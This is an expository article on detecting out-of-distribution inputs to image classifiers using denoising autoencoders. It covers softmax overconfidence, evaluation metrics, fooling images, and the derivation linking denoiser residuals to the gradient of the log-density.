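# Detecting unfamiliar inputs with confidence scores from denoising autoencoders

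## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and the job of a detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input does not resemble a machine-learning model's training examples. It matters most for classifiers, which assign every input a label from a fixed list, even when none fits. Some detectors use a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to remove noise from training examples. They pass an input through this network and measure how much the network changes it.

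Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, gives a small example of the problem. A linear classifier is trained to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 6s, and sees only those two digits in training. When it is given a 9, the right response would be "neither", but the classifier has only two possible outputs, and it returns 6. More training on 0s and 6s would not fix this, because training divides the whole space of possible images between the two labels. Spigler calls this overgeneralisation. Very little of that space contains digits, and randomly chosen pixel values have a negligible chance of forming a recognisable picture.

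### What a classifier puts out

A neural-network classifier first computes one number for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. Suppose that, for the 9, the classifier produces a logit of 1 for the class "0" and 4 for the class "6". Since $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the class "6" gets a probability of $54.6 / 57.3$, or about 95%. Users tend to read that figure as the classifier's confidence.

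Logits of −9 and −6 would have given the same 95%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a logit is loosely a measure of how well the image matches a class, then an image that matches both classes very poorly, but "6" slightly better, can still be classified as a 6 with high confidence. The probability shows which known label fits best, assuming one of them is right, but gives no direct information about whether one is.

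Uncertainty about an input's class is different from uncertainty about whether the input resembles the training data, and one can be high while the other is low. A sloppy digit halfway between a 0 and a 6 may get 50% for each class although it belongs to the training data, while the unfamiliar 9 gets 95% for one class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this distinction central to their case against detectors that read the classifier's own outputs or internal features. They imagine a classifier that learned only to separate cars from trucks and then receives a picture of a dog. If the dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the output may well be a confident "truck". Training gave the network no reason to learn to tell dogs from trucks, even though they are easy to tell apart.

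That is a reason to get the evidence from something other than the classifier, such as a second network that models the inputs themselves. It doesn't support any particular second network, though, and Li and colleagues are nearly as critical of detectors built on generative models.

### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training examples. For the 0/6 classifier, it covers the images you would get by collecting more 0s and 6s from similar writers and scanning them in the same way. Inputs from this distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution.

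An input can differ from the training data in more than one way. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the old labels still apply. The 9 is an example of semantic shift, while a typewritten 6 is an example of covariate shift, and most people would want the classifier to still call it a 6. Yang and colleagues report that most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift, but they allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where one may want a model to reject any scan that departs from the training distribution, whatever it shows. The choice matters for autoencoders because they learn from images without labels, so they have no obvious way to treat a strange typeface as harmless and a strange digit as a reason to reject.

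Researchers also distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which do not. For the 0/6 classifier, a 9 is near-OOD and a photograph of a street is far-OOD. The 9 is probably harder to detect.

Several research communities work on versions of the problem under overlapping names. The table lists a typical test for each. MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

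| Task | Typical test | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Train on CIFAR-10, then mix in pictures from another collection, such as house numbers | Reject the foreign pictures and go on classifying the others |
| Open-set recognition | Train on six of the MNIST digits, test on all ten | Label the six known digits correctly, reject the other four |
| One-class recognition | Train on a single MNIST digit, test on all ten | Accept that digit, reject the other nine |
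| Detection of deliberately altered inputs | Change the pixels of a valid picture so that the classifier errs | Reject the altered picture |

OOD detection and open-set recognition differ mostly by convention. Yang and colleagues observe that open-set researchers split one dataset by class while OOD researchers add a second dataset, and that both groups study semantic shift. The distinction has since faded further. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, counted papers at leading venues that used models trained jointly on images and text. They found none on open-set recognition up to June 2024, and the open-set benchmarks had moved into OOD detection as the hard cases.

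They also describe a change in the meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Models like CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, are trained on such broad data that hardly any picture is unfamiliar to them. For these models, an OOD input is one that fits none of the class names a user has supplied. The older meaning, an input unlike the training data, still applies to a denoising autoencoder trained on the classifier's training examples.

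One-class recognition is the limiting case of open-set recognition, with only one known class. Softmax can't help identify unfamiliar inputs in this case, because its formula reduces to $e^z / e^z$, which is 1 for every input, so the detector has to identify them on its own.

Deliberately altered inputs need to be considered separately from other unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues classify them as covariate shift, which fits the definition because the pixels change while the label stays the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, left them to a separate work. That separation makes sense because an attacker can try thousands of alterations and keep the one that gets through, whereas a 9 in the post does not change in response to the detector. (A similar search produces fooling inputs, which are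 images that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence.) A detector that catches every 9 may therefore do badly against an attacker, so it needs separate tests.

### Autoencoders and denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder turns an input, such as the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image of a digit, into a code, which is a list of numbers that is usually shorter than the input. The decoder turns the code back into an image, called the reconstruction. Training, which needs no labels, adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the input. The training loss is usually the squared difference between corresponding pixels, summed or averaged over the image.

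If the code has enough room, the network can learn to copy whatever it receives, which makes it useless as a detector because it reproduces a 9 as faithfully as a 6. Two remedies are to shorten the code and to add noise to the training inputs. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008), Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues proposed training on damaged inputs so that the network's internal representations would withstand partial corruption. They wanted better starting points for training deep networks, not a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

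The training loop is short enough for Fleuret, in *Denoising autoencoders*, to fit it on a lecture slide:

1. Take a batch of clean training examples.
2. Add random Gaussian noise to every value (on the slide its standard deviation, the noise level, is 0.1).
3. Pass the noisy batch through the network.
4. Compute the squared difference between the output and the clean examples.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce that difference, and repeat with the next batch.

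Importantly, step 4 compares the network's output with the clean example. Suppose an image has three pixels with the values 0, 1 and 1, and noise changes them to 0.1, 0.8 and 1.1. A network that copied its input would have a total squared error of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06, while one that returned 0, 0.9 and 1 would have an error of 0.01. To do better than copying, the network has to learn something about what clean examples look like.

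In the handout for the same lecture, Fleuret demonstrates how much a denoising autoencoder can learn. He erases each pixel of MNIST digits with a probability of 0.9. A person can barely read the remaining dots, but the autoencoder still restores most of the digits. Fleuret explains that few digits are compatible with those dots. He also notes that the autoencoder does not properly restore a 0 with a gap in its line, which is abnormal for this data.

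Detection with a denoising autoencoder uses that failure. A network that has learned to remove noise from the training data should change familiar inputs little and unfamiliar inputs more. A user can then judge from the size of the change whether to trust the classifier's label.

This assumption needs testing. The training loss measures errors only on noisy copies of training examples, so it does not determine what the network does with a 9. The network might bend the 9 towards a 6, a large change that would be easy to notice. It might equally have learned something general about pen strokes and return the 9 almost unchanged.

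### Scores, thresholds and how to measure a detector

At test time, the detector typically reconstructs the input without adding noise, then subtracts the input from the reconstruction. The difference is the residual, and its length is the reconstruction error. This error serves as an OOD score because a large error is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input. A confidence score is instead high for familiar inputs, and Spigler built one from the reconstruction error.

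Someone has to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions. The detector accepts inputs with an OOD score at or below the threshold and keeps the classifier's label for them. It rejects the others, which might then go to a person. The threshold can be chosen using valid examples held back from training. A lower threshold rejects more unfamiliar inputs but also more valid ones.

Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors because one kind of input may be far more common than the other. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. They instead use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector rejects against the share of familiar inputs that it rejects by mistake. The area under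 it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

With a handful of inputs one can compute it by hand. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the detector for the 0/6 classifier gives reconstruction errors of 1, 2 and 4 to a neat 0, a neat 6 and a sloppy 6, and errors of 3, 5 and 6 to a 9, a letter K and a photograph. That makes nine pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input:

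| | Neat 0 (1) | Neat 6 (2) | Sloppy 6 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (3) | correct order | correct order | wrong order |
| K (5) | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| Photograph (6) | correct order | correct order | correct order |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half a correct pair. If the 9 had scored 4, the same as the sloppy 6, the AUROC would have been 8.5/9, or about 0.94.

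Only the order of the scores matters, so a misleading probability can still make a useful score. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed pure Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier and got an average top probability of 91%, which is far too high if read as confidence. Yet the same probabilities separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. A second common measure is therefore the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, often written FPR95 in papers. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of valid inputs, so lower is better. The example has only three valid inputs, so exactly 95% is impossible and the threshold has to accept all three. At that threshold, 4, the detector also accepts the unfamiliar input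 that scored 9, which gives a false-positive rate of one in three even though the AUROC is 0.89.

The gap can be much wider. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, tested detectors on artificial networks of linked nodes, some of which belonged to classes absent from training. One detector had an AUROC of 0.61, modest but above chance, and accepted 91.6% of the unfamiliar nodes at the 95% setting. A detector that accepted nodes at random would have accepted about 95%. Cai and colleagues also warn that some papers reverse the measure, fixing the share of unfamiliar inputs rejected at 95% and reporting how many valid inputs are wrongly rejected. That figure is not interchangeable with the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the 95% setting.

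Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of valid inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. It rejects 80 of the unfamiliar inputs but also 495 of the 9,900 valid ones, so fewer than one in seven of the inputs it rejects are unfamiliar.

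## Why classifiers are confident far from their training data

A classifier can label a 9 as a 6 with 95% confidence partly because softmax only compares the known classes with one another. But softmax could just as well return 50% for each class, which would at least alert a user, so the high confidence also depends on how the classifier divides the input space and how its logits behave far from the training data.

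Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an input, $p(y \mid x)$, and not the probability of the input itself, $p(x)$. The training loss depends only on the outputs at the training examples, so any boundary that separates the 0s from the 6s in the training set can achieve a low loss, wherever else it runs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) point out in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that the region a classifier allocates to a class may be much larger than the region its training examples occupy. Even with only black and white pixels, there are about $10^{236}$ possible images of the size used in MNIST, and a classifier trained on 60,000 examples assigns a label to every one of them.

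Still, neither softmax nor this division of the space makes high confidence inevitable. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give a counterexample, the radial basis function network. Its logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

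Here $x_l$ is a training example, $a_{kl}$ is a learned weight and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that sets how fast the terms shrink. Far from every example all the logits are close to 0, so softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. This network's confidence falls to chance where there is no data, even though it also uses softmax and divides the whole space. In most networks people use, the logits don't shrink like this.

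### How confidence grows with distance

A linear classifier with two classes shows the problem most simply. The gap between its two logits is $g = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the difference between the weights of the two classes and $b$ is the difference between their constant terms. With only two classes, softmax simplifies to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Suppose that $b$ is 0 and that some input produces a gap of 2. The classifier then gives the better class a probability of 88%. Multiplying every value in the input by ten raises the gap to 20, and the probability of the other class drops to about two in a billion. The larger input contains no new evidence for the class. It only lies ten times as far from the boundary. (If $b$ were not 0, it would shift the gap by a fixed amount, which matters less and less as the input grows.)

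Hein and colleagues proved that a large family of neural networks behaves in the same way far enough from the training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that it splits the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within region $l$ the logits are $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ and vector $a^l$ are fixed.

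The theorem assumes that no matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

In other words, scaling up almost any input far enough produces a confidence as close to 100% as one likes. The proof is short:

1. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves along a straight line away from the origin. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some point the line stays in one of them.
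2. In that last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of the region's matrix. Because the rows differ, one class has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, except for a set of inputs with zero volume.
3. The gap between that class and every other class then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, apart from a constant, and softmax sends its probability to 1 as in the linear example.

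If two rows were identical, the logits of those two classes would differ only by a constant throughout a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling, but not vision transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise affine.

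A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns inputs that can be arbitrarily large, while pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and scaled each one up until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. They then moved all the values back into the permitted range, and each of the four networks tested still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 28.1, clipping would set about 96% of the values to the maximum, so the house-number network apparently gave high confidence to images that were almost entirely white.

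Distance from the training data explains less of the confidence on the 9, which is a valid image and resembles the 0s and 6s quite closely. Meaningless images also do not always produce high confidence. On smoothed noise that had not been scaled up, the average top probability was 46% for the MNIST network and 83% for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

### Images that fool a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2014 that a search can find meaningless but valid images that networks classify with very high confidence. They tested LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to images and kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. One version changed pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. The other used a small network to compute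 each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations for both static and patterns, although the images look nothing like handwritten digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. With patterns, its median reached 88.1% in 5,000 generations.

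Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get recognisable pictures. Some of the patterns they got instead did contain a trace of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". They argue that the search needed only the features that set a class apart from the others, not everything in a typical example.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the tests on AlexNet, which dates from 2012, and on two more recent designs, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also added a simpler search, which starts from a black image, changes one colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the probability of the target class. The table shows the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes when each search could query the network 50,000 times per class.

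| Network | Regular patterns | Static | A few pixels on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.2% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.8% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

With the original, shorter search, static gave a median of 25.9% on AlexNet, close to the 2014 figure. The low figure therefore seems to have resulted from the length of the search rather than any resistance in the network. Some classes were harder than the medians suggest, and the mean for ResNet-50 in the last column is 79.5%. The ViT-B/16 result is the most informative because the theorem does not apply to that network, yet it was the easiest to fool, judging by how quickly confidence rose, in two of the three searches with the longer budget. However, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are standard designs from 2015 and 2020, not the strongest vision models of 2025.

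Evidence on newer models is less direct. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and on DINOv3, which learns from images without labels. Both turn an image into a vector, and users compare vectors by the angle between them. Changing about 0.3% of a white image's colour values made OpenCLIP rank the intended class name first among 1,000 in 94% of cases. For DINOv3, which has no text input, the targets were average vectors of real photographs, and the search succeeded in 86% of cases.

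These are similarities, not softmax confidences, and the two teams overlap, so they don't independently confirm the classifier results. They do suggest that the failure can occur without unlimited growth of the logits, because this similarity measure cannot exceed 1.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) alters ordinary pictures to make them hard for people to recognize while a ResNet-152 classifier stays confident. CLIP, which served as a stand-in for human recognition, identified only 33% of ImageNet pictures altered at the strongest setting, compared with 61% when random noise of the same strength was added instead.

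All of these images came from a deliberate search. They show that confident mistakes are easy to find, but not how often a classifier would make one on pictures from an ordinary camera.

### Missing familiar features

Detectors that use the largest logit as a confidence score work better than one might expect on ordinary pictures of new objects. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that these detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones.

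The last hidden layer of a classifier computes a list of features, and each logit is a weighted sum of them. Training encourages features that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar object tends to activate fewer of these features, which lowers the logits, but the network may have no feature that responds to what is new about the object.

Missing features can lower the logits considerably while barely changing the softmax probability. Suppose the classifier that knows only cars and trucks gives a typical truck a logit of 12 for "truck" and 2 for "car", and gives a picture of a dog 5 and 1 (the numbers are invented). The largest logit is less than half as large for the dog, but the gap between the two logits is still 4, so softmax gives "truck" a probability of 98%.

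Some of the evidence comes from counting active features. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then tested it on all ten. On average, about ten features exceeded a chosen activation level for pictures from the known classes, compared with about six for pictures from the new classes.

Their most direct test used photographs in which the outlines of the objects were known. They blurred only the object and recorded which features weakened, since those features must depend at least partly on the object. They then looked at 857 photographs from seven classes absent from training. In these photographs, weaker activity in the object-dependent features that supported the predicted class accounted for virtually all the variation in the largest logit. In the photograph whose largest logit was lowest, these features reduced it by 6.2 compared with a typical known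 image, and all the other features together reduced it by 1.3.

The hypothesis also implies that hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54, little better than chance. They also predicted that training on extra classes would help by producing more informative features. Adding 80 classes to the ten known ones raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the detector ignored the logits of the extra classes. This second result supports the hypothesis less strongly, because more varied training data should help somewhat under almost any account of classifiers.

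If the hypothesis is right, an unfamiliar object that shares many features with a known class should be especially hard to recognize as unfamiliar. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where new categories closely resemble the training categories and tend to get a familiar label with high confidence. A photograph with both a known and an unknown object is similarly difficult, because the known object can activate all the features the classifier needs for a confident prediction.

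The hypothesis also fits fooling images, though more loosely. A search can raise the probability of "baseball" by adding a familiar feature, such as red stitching, without producing an image of a baseball.

### A confidence threshold and an "other" class

The simplest remedy is to reject an input when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. This catches some unfamiliar inputs, because weaker features often also mean smaller gaps between logits. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) found that thresholding helped somewhat but was still weak. They argue that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce the low probabilities it relies on, and they propose replacing softmax with a method called OpenMax.

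A confidence threshold can fail completely against inputs chosen for high confidence. Hein and colleagues searched near noise images for the inputs that gave the highest confidence. The average confidence rose to 100%, to three decimal places, for all four of their normally trained networks, and the AUROC was never above 0.035. An AUROC so far below 0.5 means that the noise almost always received higher confidence than real test images, so any threshold that accepted the real images would also accept the noise. Dividing all the logits by a constant before softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data either, because the gap between the logits still grows without limit, only more slowly.

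Another approach is to add an "other" class and train the classifier to put unfamiliar examples there. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with their fooling images. It worked fairly well on ImageNet, where training a new network with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class lowered the median confidence reached by the same kind of search from 88.1% to 11.7%. It failed on MNIST. After 15 rounds of fooling and retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

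Nguyen and colleagues also gave the new ImageNet network 70 patterns that people had bred with the same kind of image generator and could recognise as objects. The network put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had apparently learned what pictures from that generator look like, rather than how to tell whether a picture shows an object.

The more recent attempt by Gupta and colleagues had less success. Adding a class of fooling images reduced AlexNet's median confidence on regular patterns only from 90.8% to 84.0%. The obvious difference is that they retrained only the final layer, leaving the features unchanged, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. ResNet-50 did become much harder to fool with static, on which its median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. But the search that changes a few pixels reached 99.7% on the same retrained network when allowed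 three times as many queries.

An "other" class only adds one more region to the space that the classifier divides, and the region's boundary depends on the examples collected. Bendale and Boult note that nobody can train on all possible unknown objects. Spigler adds that the negative examples needed may far outnumber the valid ones, which would unbalance the training set.

Hein and colleagues tried a related method that needs no extra class. They trained networks to spread their probability evenly over the known classes on noise images and on the nearby images that drew the most confident predictions. This lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from other classes, the average stayed at 76%. Training on noise seems to have taught the network little about unfamiliar objects.

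Nguyen and colleagues instead suggested estimating $p(x)$ with a generative model and discounting a confident label whenever $p(x)$ is low. They could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet. Hein and colleagues later considered the approach less promising because other researchers had found that such models can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Spigler proposes a method that does not need a full estimate of $p(x)$. He argues that it may be enough to recognise inputs near the peaks of the data distribution, and that a denoising autoencoder provides the information to do so.

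## What a denoising autoencoder learns about the data

Spigler's proposal is based on a result from statistics. A network that removes Gaussian noise as well as possible moves each input in the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest, and moves it further where the rise is steeper. The residual therefore contains information about the training distribution, even though the network never estimates a probability.

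In the derivation below, $c$ is a clean example drawn from the data density $p$, and $x$ is the noisy copy that the network receives. The noise in each pixel is independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The network's reconstruction is $r(x)$.

### The best reconstruction is an average

Training penalises the squared difference between the network's output $r(x)$ for a noisy input $x$ and the clean example $c$. Many clean examples could have produced the same noisy input, but the network gives only one output for it. Suppose a pixel with the noisy value 0.6 was originally 0 in 30% of cases and 1 in 70%. If the network outputs 1, its average squared error is 0.3. If it outputs 0.7, the error is $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$, which is the minimum. In general, the best output is the average of the possible clean values, weighted by how probable each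 is given the noisy input.

The same holds for whole images. Write $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[c \mid x]$ for the average clean example given $x$. The expected error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert r(x) - c \rVert^2 \mid x\right] = \lVert r(x) - m(x) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert m(x) - c \rVert^2 \mid x\right]$$

The network cannot change the second part, and the first is 0 when $r(x) = m(x)$. Reconstructions from very noisy images therefore tend to look blurred, since they are averages of several plausible originals.

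The best answer for the pixel depends on the loss. With the absolute difference, it would be the median, which is 1. Binary cross-entropy, another common loss for pixel values between 0 and 1, has the same optimum as squared error.

### From the average to the slope of the density

The noisy inputs have their own density, which is the data density blurred by the noise:

$$p_\sigma(x) = \int p(c)\, g(x - c)\, dc, \qquad g(u) \propto e^{-\lVert u \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

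Four steps connect its slope to the average clean example.

1. The derivative of the Gaussian is $\nabla_x\, g(x - c) = \frac{c - x}{\sigma^2}\, g(x - c)$.
2. Differentiating the blurred density therefore gives $\nabla p_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \int (c - x)\, p(c)\, g(x - c)\, dc$.
3. Now divide both sides by $p_\sigma(x)$. By Bayes' rule, $p(c)\, g(x - c) / p_\sigma(x)$ is the probability density of $c$ given $x$, so the right-hand side becomes $(\mathbb{E}[c \mid x] - x) / \sigma^2$.
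4. The left-hand side, $\nabla p_\sigma(x) / p_\sigma(x)$, is the gradient of $\log p_\sigma(x)$. The best reconstruction is $\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]$, so

$$r(x) - x = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(x)$$

The gradient of the log-density points in the direction in which $\log p_\sigma$ rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. Because it is the gradient of a logarithm, it measures proportional change in the density, so doubling the density everywhere in a neighbourhood leaves it unchanged.

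Step 1 depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the noise erases pixels, as in Fleuret's demonstration with MNIST digits, the best reconstruction is still the average of the originals compatible with the corrupted image, but the residual is no longer a gradient.

### An example with one number

Suppose that each example is a single number, that the data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Variances add, so the noisy data are Gaussian with variance $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. The slope of their log-density is $-x / 0.05 = -20x$. Multiplying by $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ gives

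$$r(x) - x = -0.8x, \qquad r(x) = 0.2x$$

The factor 0.2 is the data's share of the total variance, 0.01 out of 0.05. The best denoiser keeps that share of any deviation and removes the rest as noise.

An input of 0.1 moves to 0.02, and an input of 1 moves to 0.2. The residuals are −0.08 and −0.8, so an input ten times as far from the mean has a residual ten times as long. A detector can use this length to flag inputs far from the data, unlike the linear classifier's confidence, which rose with distance from the boundary.

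Many papers, including Spigler's, state the formula for the original density $p$ in the limit of small noise. In the example, the unblurred data have a log-density slope of $-x / 0.01$, so using $p$ in place of $p_\sigma$ would predict a residual of $-4x$ and move an input of 0.1 to −0.3, well past the mean. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the two formulas nearly agree, with an exact residual of $-0.0099x$ and a small-noise estimate of $-0.01x$.

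### What the derivatives of the reconstruction add

The Jacobian of $r$ is the table of derivatives $\partial r_i / \partial x_j$, which record how much each output pixel changes when one input pixel changes slightly. The corresponding table of second derivatives of $\log p_\sigma$ is its Hessian, which describes how the log-density curves. Differentiating both sides of the residual formula connects them:

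$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x} - I = \sigma^2\, \nabla^2 \log p_\sigma(x)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian of a network that copies its input.

The Jacobian also measures how uncertain the clean example remains once the noisy one is known. To see this, take the logarithm of Bayes' rule and differentiate with respect to $x$. The result is

$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \frac{c - x}{\sigma^2} - \nabla \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{c - r(x)}{\sigma^2}$$

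where the second equality uses the residual formula. Differentiating $r(x) = \int c\, p(c \mid x)\, dc$ then brings in the factor $(c - r(x)) / \sigma^2$ under the integral, and the average of $c\,(c - r(x))^\top$ is the covariance of $c$. So

$$\sigma^2\, \frac{\partial r}{\partial x} = \operatorname{Cov}[c \mid x]$$

In the one-number example, the derivative is 0.2 everywhere. Subtracting 1 gives −0.8, which equals 0.04 times the curvature of −20. The variance of the clean number given the noisy one is $0.04 \times 0.2 = 0.008$, which is a standard deviation of about 0.09. The standard deviation without the noisy number is 0.1, so with this much noise the observation reduces the uncertainty only a little.

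*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) uses both identities in a detector based on diffusion models and credits the covariance identity to the statistician Miyasawa. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Here, an eigenvalue is the factor by which $r$ stretches or shrinks a small change in a particular direction, so an ideal denoiser never reverses a small change to its input. It can amplify one where the clean example is more uncertain than the noise alone would make it, for instance midway between two groups of training examples. The log-density curves upwards there, and Spigler uses this to tell such gaps from the peaks.

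For images, the eigenvalues differ greatly between directions. Suppose that two-dimensional data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the derivative of the best reconstruction is $1 / 1.04 \approx 0.96$ in the first direction and $0.0001 / 0.0401 \approx 0.0025$ in the second. Handwritten digits are somewhat like this, since their slant varies freely while an isolated bright pixel in a corner almost never occurs. The denoiser therefore keeps nearly all of a change in slant and removes nearly all of a stray pixel.

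### Where the results come from

Statisticians knew the residual formula long before anyone trained a denoising autoencoder. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) names it after Tweedie and traces it to a 1956 report by Robbins. Zhang also credits Robbins with the version for Gaussian noise. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), who apply the formula to image processing, credit a 1961 paper by Miyasawa. The formula is exact at any noise level (Kadkhodaie, 2020).

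The statisticians wanted to correct noisy measurements. If a geneticist estimates the effects of thousands of gene variants, the largest estimates will probably be too large, because chance errors helped make them the largest. The formula shows how much to shrink each estimate. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* stresses that this requires only the density of the measurements, not the distribution of the true effects.

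A denoising autoencoder uses the formula in reverse. Estimating the density of images with hundreds of pixels is difficult, but training a network to remove noise from them is fairly easy. Subtracting the input from the network's output then gives the slope of the density without requiring an estimate of the density itself.

Vincent (2011), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders*, made the link to neural networks. Score matching is an earlier method for fitting a model of a probability distribution. Papers call the gradient of the log-density the "score" (this has nothing to do with an OOD score), and the method fits the model's gradient to that of the data. This avoids the constant that makes a density integrate to 1, which is usually too expensive to compute. Vincent proved that one can fit the gradient of the blurred density without knowing it, by using $(c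 - x) / \sigma^2$ as the target for each pair of a clean and a noisy example. If the model's gradient is $(r(x) - x) / \sigma^2$, the squared difference from that target is

$$\left\lVert \frac{r(x) - x}{\sigma^2} - \frac{c - x}{\sigma^2} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert r(x) - c \rVert^2}{\sigma^4}$$

which is the denoising loss divided by a constant. Training the autoencoder and fitting the gradient are therefore the same task. Vincent's result applies to autoencoders of a particular form, whose residual is by construction the gradient of some function.

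Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, removed that restriction. They placed no constraint on $r$ and showed that its best value at any noise level is a weighted average of the data around $x$. They then let the noise shrink and obtained

$$r(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x) + o(\sigma^2)$$

where $o(\sigma^2)$ stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with $\sigma^2$. This version describes the original density, but it holds only in the limit and only where $p(x)$ is not 0. How small the noise has to be may also differ from one input to the next, so no single noise level need be small enough for all of them.

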